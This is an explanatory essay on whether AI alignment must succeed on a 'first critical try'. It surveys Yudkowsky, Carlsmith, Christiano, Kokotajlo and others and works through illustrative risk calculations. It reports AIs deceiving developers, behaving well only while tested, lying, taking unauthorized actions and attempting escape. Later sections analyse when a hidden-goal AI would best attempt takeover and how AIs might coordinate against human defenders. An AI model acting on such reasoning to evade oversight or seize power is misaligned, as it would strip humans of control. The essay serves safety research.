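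A third commenter describes each of Yudkowsky's three cases as a race between errors and corrections. Viking 1 lost its only means of correction, nobody detected the vapor building up in Mars Observer, and France misjudged how quickly both armies could move. This makes the comparison with AI more precise, because people can try to estimate how quickly an AI could cause harm and how quickly they would notice and respond. The three cases don't provide those estimates for AI. Yudkowsky also chose them because they failed, so they can't show how often ambitious projects fail.

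### When is a single chance worrying?

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, points out that people take irreversible chances all the time. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water can't learn from the mistake if the water contains a deadly poison. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely.

The same is true of *existential risks*, which threaten human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. By definition, people can't learn from such a disaster after it happens. But Carlsmith says this is worrying only if the disaster is reasonably likely. His example is a small experiment near a supervolcano. The experiment would be a critical try if it could cause an eruption that killed everyone, but going ahead might still be reasonable if all the evidence suggested that such an eruption was extremely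 unlikely.

People also sometimes succeed at complicated things the first time, as they did with the moon landing, usually by practicing in safer conditions that resemble the real ones closely enough. With AI, researchers can learn from failures that don't kill everyone, for example by catching an AI that attempts to take over. Carlsmith therefore thinks the important question is whether they can learn enough from safe conditions. One reason they might not is that AIs could work against efforts to discover what they want.

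If every existential risk is irreversible, it may seem redundant to say that AI gives humanity only one chance. A commenter on *Irretrievability* asked whether there was any extinction problem that people could try to solve more than once. Another commenter answered with two ways of stopping an asteroid:

- People could send a spacecraft to deflect it while it was still years away. If this failed, they could learn from the failure and send another.
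- They could build a shield close to Earth. They would find out whether it worked only when the asteroid arrived, and by then it would be too late to build a better one.

The asteroid would cause extinction in both cases, but only the shield is a critical try. Launching a superintelligent AI resembles building the shield, because an AI with the wrong goals could prevent anyone from launching a better one.

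### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith connects the first critical try to the first time AI has a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that one or more AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. Until then, people are safe from a takeover because the AI is too weak, but afterward their safety depends on what the AI chooses to do. People might not know when this point arrives, and more powerful systems could later present further critical tries.

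Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of advantage and asks whether people could avoid each one while still using superhuman AI.

| Kind of advantage | How AI could disempower humanity | How avoidable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI acts without help from others | Possibly avoidable, if the rest of the world is strong enough to stop any single AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs work together | Harder to avoid, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
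| Short-term correlation | Several AIs seek power separately within a short time | Harder still, because keeping the AIs from communicating isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | Several AIs seek power separately over a longer time | Easier than short-term correlation, because people have longer to notice and stop each one |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI could ever take over the world. They could do this by keeping power widely distributed and by improving defensive technology. But many of the defenders may be AIs too. For example, people might need one superintelligent AI to protect computers from another, or to supervise an AI whose work they can't understand. If the AIs on both sides cooperated, people might be helpless.

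People could limit this risk by preventing the AIs from communicating secretly, or by relying more on tools that aren't agents. Carlsmith expects this to become difficult with highly superintelligent AIs, and thinks some group of them would probably gain a coordination advantage if AI development continued unchecked.

AIs could also disempower humanity without any agreement among themselves. Suppose one escapes from a company and copies itself onto computers in one country, and another does the same somewhere else. People may have dealt with the first escape if the second comes six months later, but they may be unable to deal with either if the two are a few days apart. A war or natural disaster could encourage several AIs to seek power at once, and one AI's attempt could prompt others to join in.

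More has to go wrong in these cases than in a unilateral takeover, because several AIs must have harmful goals. This gives less protection if developers trained the AIs on similar data with similar methods, because the AIs might then share the same flaw. Yudkowsky also doubts that superintelligent AIs would keep each other in check on humanity's behalf, since they could get more for themselves by reaching an agreement that left people out.

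### Can weaker AI help people prepare?

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI will permanently disempower humanity, and he agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he says Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures.

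Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot this way. For example, before any AI is capable of taking over, they can study how AIs learn to deceive their developers. Yudkowsky worries that deception would hide other problems until it was too late. Christiano answers that if researchers fail to solve deception, the hidden problems won't matter because people will already be dead, and if they succeed, they can study the other problems.

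He also expects AI to become very useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He sees no reason why developers would have to align a weak AI and then leap suddenly to a very powerful one, since they could keep training the AI as its abilities gradually increased.

Christiano is more worried about whether companies will act on what researchers learn. Engineers in most fields have to fix serious problems to get their product to work. Companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. The French generals who ignored their own war games illustrate this concern better than they illustrate Yudkowsky's doubts about testing.

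Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, criticized Yudkowsky in 2022 for downplaying the value of trial and error. In the 2026 discussion of *Irretrievability*, he said that each level of AI capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, but that people can reduce it substantially by working with weaker AI first. They can test alignment methods, strengthen the world's defenses and have the weaker AI do useful research.

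How much this helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks expects the danger to recur for a limited number of rounds, ending in either a catastrophe or AIs that people could trust to handle the problem from then on.

### Many small steps instead of one large one

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes how such a series of rounds might work:

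1. Developers train AI agents to do research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months. People can still check whether the agents follow instructions.
2. They ask these agents to build an AI that people can trust with 24-month tasks.
3. That AI builds a slightly more capable successor that follows instructions in a wider range of situations, and the process continues.

Each AI would have to align a successor only slightly more capable than itself. It would also need a way to judge that successor, which it could do by withholding information. For instance, it could ask the successor to forecast events that had already happened, then compare the forecasts with outcomes the successor hadn't seen.

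The post's author thinks this could work partly because obedience to instructions already generalizes well. Models trained to follow instructions on a narrow set of tasks, such as answering questions in English, also followed instructions in other languages and in programming.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject this kind of plan in their book because they think an AI that could solve the alignment problem would have to be smarter than the most brilliant people, and therefore too dangerous to trust. The post counters that many AIs, each capable of a year's research, might be enough. If one such AI was trustworthy, running a thousand copies wouldn't suddenly make them want to take over.

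A commenter on the post sees a problem with the first step. People can check whether a coding agent has tampered with its tests, but it is harder to tell whether a change to an AI makes it more obedient or just better at avoiding supervision. The commenter recalls a simulated robot hand that learned to appear to hold a ball, because this was easier than holding one and the human graders couldn't see the difference.

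Taking small steps also doesn't guarantee that the last one will be safe. A commenter on *Irretrievability* imagines people who worry that a large nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They could first test a bomb one-tenth as powerful, then one two-tenths as powerful, and so on. These tests would make the disaster less likely only if people learned something from the smaller explosions about what it takes to ignite the atmosphere.

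Each generation of AI could also be a separate critical try. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects several such tries. Even two independent tries, each with a one-third chance of failure, would have a 56% chance of at least one failure.

### Does a good plan remove the danger?

Yudkowsky argues that humanity still gets only one chance under plans that are meant to give it more, such as having AIs align their successors or watch each other, because if the whole plan fails, everyone dies and nobody can try a different one. He compares this to an airplane, whose wings keep it in the air but don't make it weightless, so it will still fall if they stop working.

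He is right that a plan for avoiding disaster doesn't by itself make the disaster survivable. But we can't infer from our exposure to disaster how likely the plan is to fail. Everyone on an airplane is exposed to gravity, and almost everyone lands safely. To judge the risk, a passenger needs to know how reliable airplanes are.

Some plans could also reduce the exposure. If the world's defenses could defeat any single AI, no AI would have a unilateral advantage, and the world could survive failing to align one of them. Kokotajlo suggests using several layers of monitoring and protection to turn critical tries into ordinary ones. He also suggests testing AIs in conditions very similar to the dangerous case, to make that case less new, as long as the AIs can't tell they are being tested. Yudkowsky could still ask what would happen if all the defenses failed, but the dispute would then be about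 how strong the defenses are.

Yudkowsky expects plans to fail because people don't understand AI well enough. He imagines asking an aerospace engineer to use NASA's methods to design a contagious virus that would stop people from aging. A sensible engineer would refuse, because nobody has a good enough theory of how such a virus would work. Careful testing can make a sound design more reliable but can't make up for a missing theory. He thinks people understand aging much better than what happens inside a language model.

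This argument doesn't depend on humanity having only one chance, because the engineer would expect the virus to fail on the second and third attempts too. Yudkowsky needs the lack of understanding to explain why the first attempt would fail, and the single chance to explain why nobody could learn from the failure.

### How much do lessons from safe AI transfer?

In the 2026 discussion, several critics said they had never denied that there would be a critical try. They disagreed with Yudkowsky about how far lessons from safe trials transfer to the dangerous case. This is a matter of degree, and the critics argued that *Irretrievability* didn't settle it. Marks said the essay hadn't changed his mind because it didn't address how useful it would be to prepare with weaker AIs.

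Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had always asked whether people could learn *enough*, not whether they could learn anything. One compared his critics to someone who, when an artist wonders whether this month's sales will cover the rent, answers that selling paintings brings in money. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the value of experiments refutes Yudkowsky. But nobody in the discussion could say how much of what people learned from experiments would transfer, or how much would need to.

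People can agree on how closely safe tests resemble the dangerous case and still disagree about what would happen in the dangerous case. Suppose that 20 features of an AI's situation could affect whether it behaves well, and that safe tests match the dangerous case on 19 of them. An optimist might expect the AI to behave in much the same way, while Yudkowsky would expect the one difference to cause a disaster.

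In the comments on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one participant observes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The two countries differ in countless ways, but most of the differences don't affect the machine. A difference in voltage can, and an American toaster could burn out in Australia, where the voltage is about twice as high. To predict whether a machine will work, we need to know which differences affect it, not just how many there are.

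One important difference with AI is that the system may know whether it could get away with causing harm. Yudkowsky points out that lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they would steal a billion, since they might return the ten because it isn't worth stealing. Likewise, an AI that wanted to take over could behave well for as long as it expected an attempt to fail.

Engineers in other fields rarely have to test a system that tries to work out whether it is being tested. A car in a crash test doesn't try to work out whether its driver is a dummy or a person. Kokotajlo compares AI to a spacecraft whose software can detect when astronauts are aboard and may run differently when they are. More tests without astronauts wouldn't show how the software would behave with them aboard.

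An AI might also change without deceiving anyone. Kokotajlo imagines a huge number of AI copies working together, making discoveries and arguing about strategy and philosophy. They might sincerely want to follow their instructions at first, then change their minds after meeting ideas that never came up in testing. He compares this to testing a car in a workshop for one day and then driving it for ten years through Texas dust and Canadian snow.

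In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) doubts that there will be such a clean break between AIs that are safe to study and AIs that could take over. If abilities increase gradually, methods that work on one generation may also work on the next. A participant in the same discussion as the Australian example objects that even with gradual progress, good behavior must still carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones. But gradual progress could make this easier by giving people more chances to discover which differences matter.

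### Common ground and evidence

Yudkowsky and the critics quoted here agree on more than the tone of their debate suggests:

- AI could become capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
- If that happened, people couldn't go back and correct the mistake.
- Experiments with weaker AI can teach researchers something useful about stronger AI.

Christiano also agrees that no current plan for aligning AI is very likely to work without many changes along the way. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether people will be able to make enough of those changes in time.

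The most direct evidence about whether methods transfer comes from comparing each AI model with its successor. One side of a debate about *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that developers only need methods that carry over from one recent model to the next, not from GPT-3 all the way to GPT-5.4, and that no sudden change has yet made those methods useless. A critic replies that the transitions haven't been smooth, since o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, often lied. The critic also doubts that current models have done enough independent research to cause the kind of sudden change that Yudkowsky fears.

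OpenAI's records from 2026 are similarly mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol took more actions that its users hadn't authorized than GPT-5.5 did, so improvements in one model didn't fully carry over to the next. GPT-6 Astra then did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found a problem in one model and reduced it in a later one, which is the kind of learning that Christiano and Marks expect. But both models were too weak to prevent OpenAI from correcting them.

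According to Kraus, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares includes a fictional story about an AI called Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis when it finishes training and goes on to take over the world. Claude has now helped to prove the hypothesis without taking over, which shows that an AI can reach that level of mathematics before people lose control of it. This doesn't test the book's main argument, because the story was only an illustration and Claude may not have been able to take over if it had tried.

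Researchers could measure transfer better if, before releasing a new model, they used their tests of the previous one to predict which problems the new one would have, recorded those predictions, and then counted how many were right. A commenter on *Irretrievability* who follows research on forecasting says it would be important evidence if safety researchers at AI companies could learn a lot from one model about the next. A long record of accurate predictions would support the critics, while frequent surprises would support Yudkowsky.

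Such a record would be less useful if models learned to hide their problems. One participant in the debate about *AGI Ruin* thinks this is already becoming a concern at Anthropic. The company's tests for harmful goals depend partly on evidence that its models can't hide such goals. As the models become more capable, a good test result is less reassuring.

Kokotajlo therefore puts much of his hope in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside an AI. If researchers could read an AI's goals directly, they might catch a dangerous one before it acted, even if it behaved well in tests. Another commenter doubts this would be enough, because a company that found a problem might carry on anyway for fear that a competitor would overtake it.

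## What is left of the risk argument if mistakes can be corrected?

If a company could always undo what its AI had done, acting on a warning in time would matter much less. Only part of the case that AI could be catastrophic depends on mistakes being hard to correct. To separate that part from the rest, we can imagine a world without irreversible effects, one where no AI has to experiment to learn what an action does, and one where people always get another attempt.

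The risk argument starts from the motives of AI agents. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) treats intelligent agency as an extremely powerful force. He argues that agents much more intelligent than people, if built with the wrong objectives, would plausibly have instrumental incentives to seek power over people, since power is useful for almost any goal.

### Three imaginary worlds

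Even if people could repair any damage within a few weeks, an AI could still do a lot of harm. If it emptied a million bank accounts, many families would struggle to buy food until the banks restored their balances. Restoring the balances wouldn't change the AI's goals, so it might empty the accounts again. But no harm would be permanent, and humanity couldn't lose control of its future for good.

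If people can correct mistakes, an AI would gain little by seizing things they would soon take back. But it would have a strong reason to attack the repair system, because its other gains would last if the attack succeeded. The world is therefore reversible only if the repair system is safe from the AI.

Now suppose harm can be permanent again, but every AI knows what an action will do before taking it. Accidents caused by ignorance would stop, so no agent would delete a user's personal files while trying to set up a temporary folder. Deliberate power-seeking would continue, because it comes from an agent's goals. An AI with harmful goals would be more dangerous, since it would know in advance which plan would work.

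People could also misuse an AI that never made mistakes. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligent AI to design a deadly virus. If the AI obeys, a catastrophe doesn't require experiments or an AI with goals of its own. Nielsen thinks the power such systems would give people is a more fundamental danger than AI escaping human control.

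In the last world, a failure can do permanent damage, but people can always try again. A failed AI might destroy a city, and the survivors could build the next AI differently, but the losses would still add up. A commenter on *Irretrievability* makes this point about startups. Founders may be free to continue after a failure, but they have less money and a worse reputation with investors.

| Conclusion | If people can repair all damage | If AI never has to experiment | If people always get another attempt |
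|---|---|---|---|
| AI may have goals its makers didn't intend | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Such an AI has reasons to seek power | Survives, but weaker if the repair system is secure | Survives | Survives |
| AI may do great harm that people recover from | Survives | Survives, except for accidents due to ignorance | Survives |
| AI may do great harm just by finding out what an action does | Survives, but the harm is temporary | Fails | Survives |
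| AI may permanently disempower humanity | Fails | Survives | Fails |
| Developers have to succeed the first time | Fails | Survives | Fails |

The concern about goals remains in all three worlds, because an AI's goals depend on how people build it, not on whether they can repair the damage. For the same reason, irreversibility is no evidence that an AI will have harmful goals, since a benevolent AI would have to act in the same irreversible world. Irreversibility affects how much is at stake if the goals are wrong.

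### How much would safe trials have to teach?

Nobody can make the real world fully reversible, but developers can learn from failures that people survive. The calculation that follows is an illustration, and its starting figures are not estimates.

Suppose that an untested approach to aligning a superintelligent AI would fail with probability 0.5. Safe trials expose some of those failures beforehand, and developers fix them. If *t* is the share of failures that they find and fix in this way, the chance that a single critical try fails is

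0.5 × (1 − t)

| Share of failures found and fixed (t) | Chance that one critical try fails | Chance that at least one of five independent tries fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 76% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 23% |
| 0.98 | 1% | 5% |

With t at 0.9 the risk is 5%, and with t at 0.2 it is 40%. Yudkowsky and his critics mainly disagree about t.

The value of t depends on both the share of failures that developers find and the share of those that they fix. If trials expose 95% of failures and developers fix 95% of those, t is about 0.9. If commercial pressure leads them to fix only 40% of the failures they find, t falls to 0.38 and the risk rises to 31%. Excellent tests would therefore be of limited use to a company that ignored many of the results, which is Christiano's main worry.

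A fix may also hide a failure instead of removing it. *Will there be warning shots?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) compares AI companies unfavorably with NASA, which lost three astronauts when the Apollo 1 cabin caught fire in 1967. Investigators traced the fire to a probable cause, a worn wire near a leaky cooling line, and found that the cabin's pure oxygen and flammable materials had made it worse. Six of the seven spacecraft that NASA later sent to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when an AI misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

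In the illustration, if developers believed they had fixed 90% of failures but half of those were only hidden, t would actually be 0.45. The risk would be about 28% instead of the 5% they expected.

Retraining can still be useful when no one can fully explain why it worked. Users of GPT-6 Astra benefited from its better behavior whether or not anyone understood the cause. Not having an explanation matters most when conditions change, because developers then can't tell whether the improvement will last.

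### Several critical tries

The 23% in the table is the chance of at least one failure in five independent tries with a 5% risk each:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

If all five tries depended on the same assumption, the total risk could be as low as 5%, because either the assumption would hold every time or the first try would fail. The total also depends on whether people learn between tries. If each success halved the risk of the next try, starting from 5%, the total would stay below 10% however many tries followed.

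Like Marks, Kokotajlo expects a limited number of tries. In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, he says highly capable AIs would eventually find an alignment method that works for every later generation. The danger is greatest before then, while each generation can make its successor smarter more easily than it can make it trustworthy. Yudkowsky also thinks there is a level of ability beyond which an AI could easily align the next one.

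Another commenter is less hopeful, because AIs may keep improving and replacing each other long after people have stopped contributing much. Every generation would have to pass on good goals without a mistake, which would be much harder than building one AI that cares about people. There would also be very many of these handovers, so the risk in each would have to fall quickly.

### How many corrections fit into the time available?

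A failure that develops slowly gives people more than one chance to stop it. As another illustration, suppose that AIs outside anyone's control run 1% of the world's important computer systems. Their share doubles every month, and people can no longer recover once it reaches 50%. That takes

log₂(50) ≈ 5.6 months

If people need two months to identify the problem, agree on a response and carry it out, they have time for two full attempts. A third would finish too late, after six months. The table shows how many full attempts people could make at other speeds.

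| Time for the share to double | Time until it reaches 50% | One-month corrections | Two-month corrections | Six-month corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5.6 weeks | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 month | 5.6 months | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 months | 2.8 years | 33 | 16 | 5 |
| 1 year | 5.6 years | 67 | 33 | 11 |

Late detection reduces these numbers. With monthly doubling, if nobody notices until the share reaches 8%, three months have already passed and there is time for only one two-month attempt.

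A correction that only partly succeeds may also not be enough. The share quadruples in two months, so a correction that takes two months has to remove three-quarters of it just to bring it back to where it was when the correction began. If the correction removed only half, people would end each cycle worse off than they started.

These figures help to answer a commenter who asked Yudkowsky whether people could ban the training of advanced AI in the middle of an AI disaster, even though France couldn't build new forts in the middle of the German invasion. The answer depends on how fast governments can agree on a ban and how fast the share grows. A ban that took six months to negotiate would come too late if the share doubled every month, but governments could try five times if it doubled every six months.

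Nielsen says societies usually allow a new technology and deal with its problems as they arise. This approach has worked for thousands of innovations. For example, countries responded to the hole in the ozone layer by signing the Montreal Protocol. He doubts that the approach will keep working with superintelligent AI, because it requires abilities to grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Experts can also fail to see a sudden change coming. Admiral William Leahy, a senior adviser to President Truman, told him, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

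The time needed to correct a mistake includes the time it takes to decide to correct it. Kokotajlo describes several war games in which AIs warned the heads of their companies that they couldn't reliably align the next generation and needed to slow down. The company heads overruled them because they feared losing to competitors. The games show how participants expected company heads to behave, which is weaker evidence than a real decision. Kokotajlo thinks a real company might pause for a month but not for a year, so a correction that needed a year's work might never begin.

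People can also get used to a problem that grows slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AIs have already tried to escape in laboratory tests without causing much public alarm. If each later attempt is only slightly more competent, perhaps none will seem like news.

In some gradual scenarios, no AI tries to take over. A commenter on *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* suggests that increasingly capable AI could select against meaningful human control. Suppose one bank has its staff review every loan, while its competitor lets an AI approve loans in seconds and attracts most of the customers. The first bank then has to stop reviewing loans or go out of business. If this happens across the economy, people could lose control without any AI seeking power. This might take years, but the extra time would help only if people were willing to use it.

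### Failures that people survive but can't withdraw

The claim that humanity has one chance with AI can mean that the first serious failure would kill everyone. It can also mean that once people have deployed AI widely, they can't in practice withdraw it, just as nobody could now withdraw electricity or the internet.

Most successful technologies are hard to withdraw because people come to depend on them, but people can usually still repair and regulate them. Early general-purpose AI systems were too weak to kill everyone, so people could survive their failures and improve later versions. But companies and their customers quickly came to depend on these systems, which made them difficult to withdraw.

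A commenter on *Irretrievability* imagines a computer virus built around a language model. It might survive on so many machines that removing it would mean searching every computer on Earth with enough memory to run it. The virus would be a permanent nuisance, but people could live with it and protect their most important systems.

AI developers take a similar step when they publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They can release a safer version later, but they can't delete the copies that other people have downloaded. Anyone with a copy can remove the model's safeguards. According to Nielsen, the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made one published model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic virus. A release can be harmless for years and then become dangerous when someone finds a new use for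 the model.

Some mistakes become harder to correct because they influence the people who would correct them. Another commenter gives the example of a program that genetically engineers a whole generation and accidentally makes it unusually aggressive. Members of that generation would later vote, run companies and decide how to engineer the next one, and they might prefer children like themselves. A flawed AI could also influence whether it gets corrected if people relied on it to design its successors or advise them on whether to replace it.

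Yudkowsky places global warming between an ordinary engineering problem and a fatal one. It is unlikely to kill everyone, and people may be able to reverse some of it, but they cannot simply return to an earlier state. In such cases, people can try many times to improve the situation, but each attempt starts from the damage that earlier ones left.

A harmful process may also continue because people are unwilling to stop it, even though they could. A company might keep a profitable system running even if it could switch it off in an afternoon. Better technical controls wouldn't help in that case, but a law requiring the company to switch it off might.

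### When is it worth waiting?

If a decision is hard to reverse, it can be worth postponing until more is known. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed this in 1974, using the development of natural areas as their main example. The benefit of keeping a choice open while information arrives is now called *quasi-option value*.

Suppose that a town can build a dam in a valley. There is a 70% chance that the dam will bring a net benefit of $100 million and a 30% chance that it will cause a net loss of $100 million by destroying something valuable. If the town builds now, the expected benefit is

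0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = $40 million

The town could instead wait a year for a survey that will settle the question. Waiting costs $10 million in lost benefits, but the town then builds only if the dam is worth having:

0.7 × 100 − 10 = $60 million

Keeping the choice open avoids a 30% chance of losing $100 million, so it is worth $30 million in expectation. The delay costs $10 million, which leaves the town $20 million better off on average. The table shows how the result changes with the circumstances.

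| Circumstances | Build now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| The dam is permanent and the survey settles the question | $40 million | $60 million |
| The dam is permanent and the survey finds out nothing | $40 million | $30 million |
| The town can remove a bad dam after the survey and recover all its losses | $70 million | $60 million |
| The dam is permanent and there is a 50% chance of losing the site while waiting | $40 million | $25 million |

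Irreversibility favors waiting here only if the survey provides useful information. If the survey were right 80% of the time, waiting and acting now would be equally good, so a less reliable survey wouldn't be worth the delay. Waiting can also be the riskier choice, because the town may lose the site.

The decision to build superintelligent AI has the same structure, though nobody knows the figures. A delay is valuable if researchers use it to learn how to align such an AI, or find out that they can't. It is less valuable if they can learn little without more capable systems.

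One commenter on *Irretrievability* would like to pause at roughly human-level AI. A mistake at that level might produce a very capable computer virus or a new kind of criminal organization, which would be serious enough to learn from but wouldn't end humanity. The plan would work only if every major country were willing and able to pause, and if people judged correctly that they could handle the resulting problems.

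Another commenter argues that a worldwide ban would itself have only one chance to work. If the more careful companies stopped and the ban then failed, a less careful government might build superintelligent AI first. This is like losing the site in the dam example. If the chance of losing it is above about 29%, the town should build now, even though the survey would settle the question.

Whoever makes the decision may also not bear the losses. A construction company that shared in the dam's benefits but paid for none of the damage would value building now at $70 million and waiting at $60 million, so it would build now. An AI company has a similar incentive if it expects to keep much of the profit from success while everyone on Earth shares the harm from failure. Its managers would also die in an extinction, but they may think extinction is less likely than other people do.

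### Would a hostile AI get only one attempt?

An AI that wanted to take over would have some of the same problems as its makers. It couldn't rehearse a takeover of the real world without risking exposure, and people might shut it down if it failed. One commenter on *Irretrievability* asks whether an AI with only one chance would therefore be likely to fail too.

The blogger titotal (2024) argues in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* that overconfident AIs would probably attack too early and alert people to the danger. The name comes from a video game clip in which one player rushes into battle and ruins the team's careful plan.

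In a simple simulation, titotal imagines 1,000 AIs that secretly want to take over and need 10 years to prepare. Their estimates of how long they need average 10 years, with a standard deviation of two. Most of the AIs are nearly right, but the optimizer's curse applies again because the one with the lowest estimate attacks first, typically after a little under four years. With only 10 AIs, the first attack usually comes after about 7.5 years, and with three it has a reasonable chance of coming on time.

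A second version of the simulation releases the AIs over five years. Later AIs need less preparation and make better estimates, but the early ones still tend to attack first. Across 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years too early.

titotal presents these simulations as illustrations and not as forecasts. They assume that the AIs make independent errors. If most of them were copies of a few models, they might share the same estimate, and 1,000 AIs would behave more like three. The argument also fails if a single AI improves so quickly that it goes from harmless to unstoppable before any other has time to attack.

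Even an AI that made no errors might have to hurry. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that developers could replace the AI or change its goals through further training. Suppose an AI's chance of taking over is 10% now and rises by 10 percentage points a month, but it has a 20% chance each month of losing the opportunity. It does best to wait three or four months and then, if it still can, make an attempt with a 40% or 50% chance of success. If the monthly chance of losing the opportunity were only 5%, it would do best to wait nine months, until success was certain. Replacing AIs frequently could therefore lead them to attempt a takeover earlier, with a lower chance of success.

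One reply to the post argues that such an AI might not attack at all. If an attack were unlikely to succeed, the AI could instead trade with people for what it wanted, ask for legal rights, or try to persuade people to share its goals. According to another reply, any AI with a real chance of success would probably be fairly rational, so reckless attempts would come mainly from AIs too weak to be a serious threat.

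Yudkowsky and Soares agree that weaker AIs may cause disasters but think a superintelligent one would give no warning. One of Yudkowsky's defenders compares it to an adult who may get only one game of chess against a baby but doesn't need a second. Another commenter objects that a chess player can work out the consequences of a move exactly, whereas an AI would have to predict how billions of people would react, with no data from earlier takeovers. The first AI to attempt a takeover might be far more capable than people at some tasks and still mispredict how people would react.

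The AI may also have more than one attempt. If it released a virus that failed to spread, people might never notice, and it could try something else. An AI that had already copied itself to other computers could survive if people discovered one of its plans. A failed attempt could also be catastrophic for people without achieving the AI's goal.

Hostile AIs need only one success between them, so people have to stop every attempt. Suppose 10 AIs each make one attempt, with a 10% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If people improve their defenses after each failed attempt, enough to halve the next AI's chance, the chance of at least one success falls to 19%.

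titotal expects a strong response, because the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the Chernobyl accident both led to lasting restrictions. Yudkowsky and Soares are doubtful. They note that COVID-19 didn't lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists couldn't rule out a laboratory leak as its cause. After a disaster involving a weak AI, companies might argue that the solution was a smarter one.

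A commenter on *Irretrievability* also worries that early attempts will look too foolish for anyone to take seriously, while later AIs learn from them. If each failure raised the next AI's chance of success by two percentage points, the chance that at least one of the 10 succeeded would be 88%.
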